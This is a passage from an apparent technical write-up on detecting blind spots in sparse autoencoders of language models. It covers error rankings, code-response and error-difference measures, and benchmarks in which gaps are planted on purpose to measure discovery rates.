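They also looked for latents that detect backtracking, where a text abandons one plan and tries another. After they removed cue words such as "wait", the Mean-Chunk latent still detected 66% of the passages, while the latents from two token-level SAEs detected under 5%. On the original reasoning passages, though, one of the token-level SAEs did best overall.

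Some of this advantage comes from the averaging itself, which removes much of the detail about individual words before the SAE receives its input. The results also don't prove that token-level SAEs lack high-level concepts, since 17.2% of 65,536 latents is still about 11,000. Wang and colleagues compared latents, not error vectors.

Their argument nevertheless applies to error rankings, which also treat each token separately. Sarcasm may add 0.5 to the error of 200 tokens in a row without making any of them stand out. A researcher could instead average the error vectors over the passage, as with the chess tokens, subtract the corpus's mean error vector, and use the squared length of the result as the score. The missing sarcasm direction still contributes 0.5, while the rest of the error shrinks from 10 to 10/200, or 0.05, if it varies independently around zero. The sarcastic passage then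 scores 0.55 and an ordinary one 0.05. But errors on neighbouring tokens are probably related. If averaging the 200 tokens reduces the error only as much as averaging 20 independent ones would, the scores are 1.0 and 0.5, which is still a much larger contrast than the single-token errors of 10.5 and 10. This score needs testing on real SAEs, and it would also pick up passages in a language or format that the SAE handles badly.

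### Changes that the code barely registers

Csaba Balogh defines a blind spot differently in *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders*, published in August 2026. It is a change in the input that matters for a task but hardly changes the SAE's coefficients, which Balogh calls the code. An example is changing "the patient received 3 doses" to "8 doses". If $z$ and $z'$ are the codes before and after the change, the response is

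$$D = \frac{\|z' - z\|}{\|z\| + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Balogh measured $D$ at the last token of 600 sentence pairs in 16 families, including negation, swapped numbers and changes of drug name. The models were GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 3B. During training, an added penalty discouraged the SAE from responding strongly to some pairs in a family and weakly to others.

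The clearest evidence of lost information comes from a classifier for negation on Qwen. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 1.00 when it used the activations and 0.85 when it used an ordinary SAE's code. With the penalty, the score rose to 0.91. The normalized error on general web text changed by only 0.0006, so the improvement would not have shown up in the average error. This evidence is limited because Balogh had only 78 negation pairs for Qwen, and a follow-up on the weakest pairs was inconclusive.

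In a related Qwen experiment, the standard SAE explained 99.5% of the variance. Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component holds almost all the variance in a larger model of the same family. If the same is true of the model in this experiment, the 99.5% figure is little evidence that the SAE captures negation.

The penalty also made some results worse. Classifiers for the number of doses scored 0.04 to 0.16 lower with it. On Qwen, the error on pairs of clinical sentences rose about fivefold, while the error on general text stayed the same. The weakest responses fell in all three models when measured relative to the size of the change in the activation.

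A small $D$ doesn't prove that information is missing. Suppose the code has norm 10, and changing a number in the sentence turns off one latent with coefficient 1 and turns on another with coefficient 1. Then $D$ is √2/10, or 0.14, even though the two sentences are easy to tell apart from their codes. A classifier on the code is a better test.

High reconstruction error and failure to distinguish inputs are two kinds of blind spot, and an SAE can have either without the other. It may reconstruct two garbled strings badly and still give them very different codes. Conversely, suppose two sentences have activations $x$ and $x'$ that differ by $\delta = x' - x$ but get the same code. Their reconstructions are then identical, so their error vectors differ by exactly $\delta$, and the larger squared error must be at least $\|\delta\|^2/4$. If $\|\delta\|^2$ is 0.5, this minimum is only 0.125, which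 would be hard to notice in an ordinary error of 10.

Comparing the error vectors of the two sentences connects the approaches:

$$M = \frac{\|e(x') - e(x)\|^2}{\|\delta\|^2}$$

$M$ is 0 if the reconstruction changes exactly as the activation does, and 1 if the reconstruction doesn't change. Because the sentences share nearly all their content, much of their ordinary error may cancel, which can make a gap of 0.5 visible. Sentence pairs are good for checking doses or negation, but the researcher has to choose the changes in advance, so error rankings are better for finding problems that nobody thought to check.

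### Planting gaps to see what the procedure misses

A researcher can estimate what share of gaps an error ranking misses by creating gaps on purpose and counting how many the procedure identifies. This share can't be worked out from the gaps the ranking finds in ordinary use. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) used deliberately created gaps to test this for image classifiers.

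The SpotCheck benchmark generates simple images and trains a classifier to predict whether each contains a square. To plant a blind spot, it mislabels all training images of one kind, such as those with both a square and a circle. It then checks that the classifier is about 99% accurate on other images and almost always wrong on the mislabelled kind.

If $R$ is a reported group and $G$ a planted blind spot, the precision is

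$$\text{precision}(R, G) = \frac{|R \cap G|}{|R|}$$

A group belongs to a blind spot if at least 80% of the group's members are in it. The blind spot counts as found if the groups belonging to it together cover at least 80% of it, so "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" can together count as finding "zebras". The discovery rate is the share of planted blind spots found, and the false discovery rate is the share of reported groups that don't belong to any planted blind spot.

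| Method | Discovery rate, synthetic images | False discovery rate, synthetic images | Discovery rate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

PlaneSpot, Plumb and colleagues' own method, clusters images in two dimensions. All four methods did worse on photographs, even though the researchers lowered both thresholds to 0.5. They also did worse when a classifier had several blind spots, often because they merged those blind spots into one group. An SAE may well have hundreds of blind spots. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) later reused the benchmark to test another method.

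The easiest way to create known gaps in an SAE is to delete latents with well-tested descriptions. In a TopK SAE, the researcher should set these latents to zero before the top k are selected, so that other latents can take their places. Deletion probably makes the test too easy, because an SAE trained without those latents would have adapted its other directions to partly compensate for their absence.

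A more realistic test trains two SAEs from the same random start, one on all the text and one on text without, for example, chess. The language model stays the same, so it still represents chess. But leaving out a category may not create much of a gap in what the SAE captures. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on image data without one class, tench (a fish), and found that combinations of latents could still partly detect it. In *PEAK* (2026), an SAE for an image generator had latents that picked out Mario even though its training prompts never mentioned him.

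The gap can also be large. *SAeUron* (2025) trained an SAE on half of an image generator's 50 styles and used it to make the generator unlearn styles. The success rate was 99.8% for the styles the SAE was trained on and 51% for the others. *TaxoSAE* (2026) assigned latents to named animals during training, and the highest score among those latents fell by half on animals outside the training set. The researcher should therefore confirm that each planted category has higher error in the SAE trained without it than in the control.

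Suppose a researcher deletes 20 latents and the procedure returns 15 categories. Eight of them each match a different deleted latent, so the discovery rate is 8/20, or 40%. The other seven may be mistakes, or they may describe concepts that the SAE already missed before the deletion. If five of the seven also appear when the researcher runs the procedure on the intact SAE, the false discovery rate is between 2/15 and 7/15, or 13% and 47%. As a separate check on false alarms, the researcher can shuffle the scores among tokens with similar positions, frequencies and activation lengths, after which any category the procedure returns is false.

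No one seems to have run such a test on an SAE error ranking. Zhang and colleagues come closest with the missing tench, but they tested whether the remaining latents could detect it, not whether the errors would reveal its absence. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) could be a starting point. It measures how many features an SAE recovers from artificial activations, and because every feature is known, the false discovery rate could be calculated exactly. But artificial activations come without text, so they can test only the ranking and the clustering. Testing the names requires a real language model, ideally with planted gaps of several sizes to show how much error a missing concept must add before the procedure names it.
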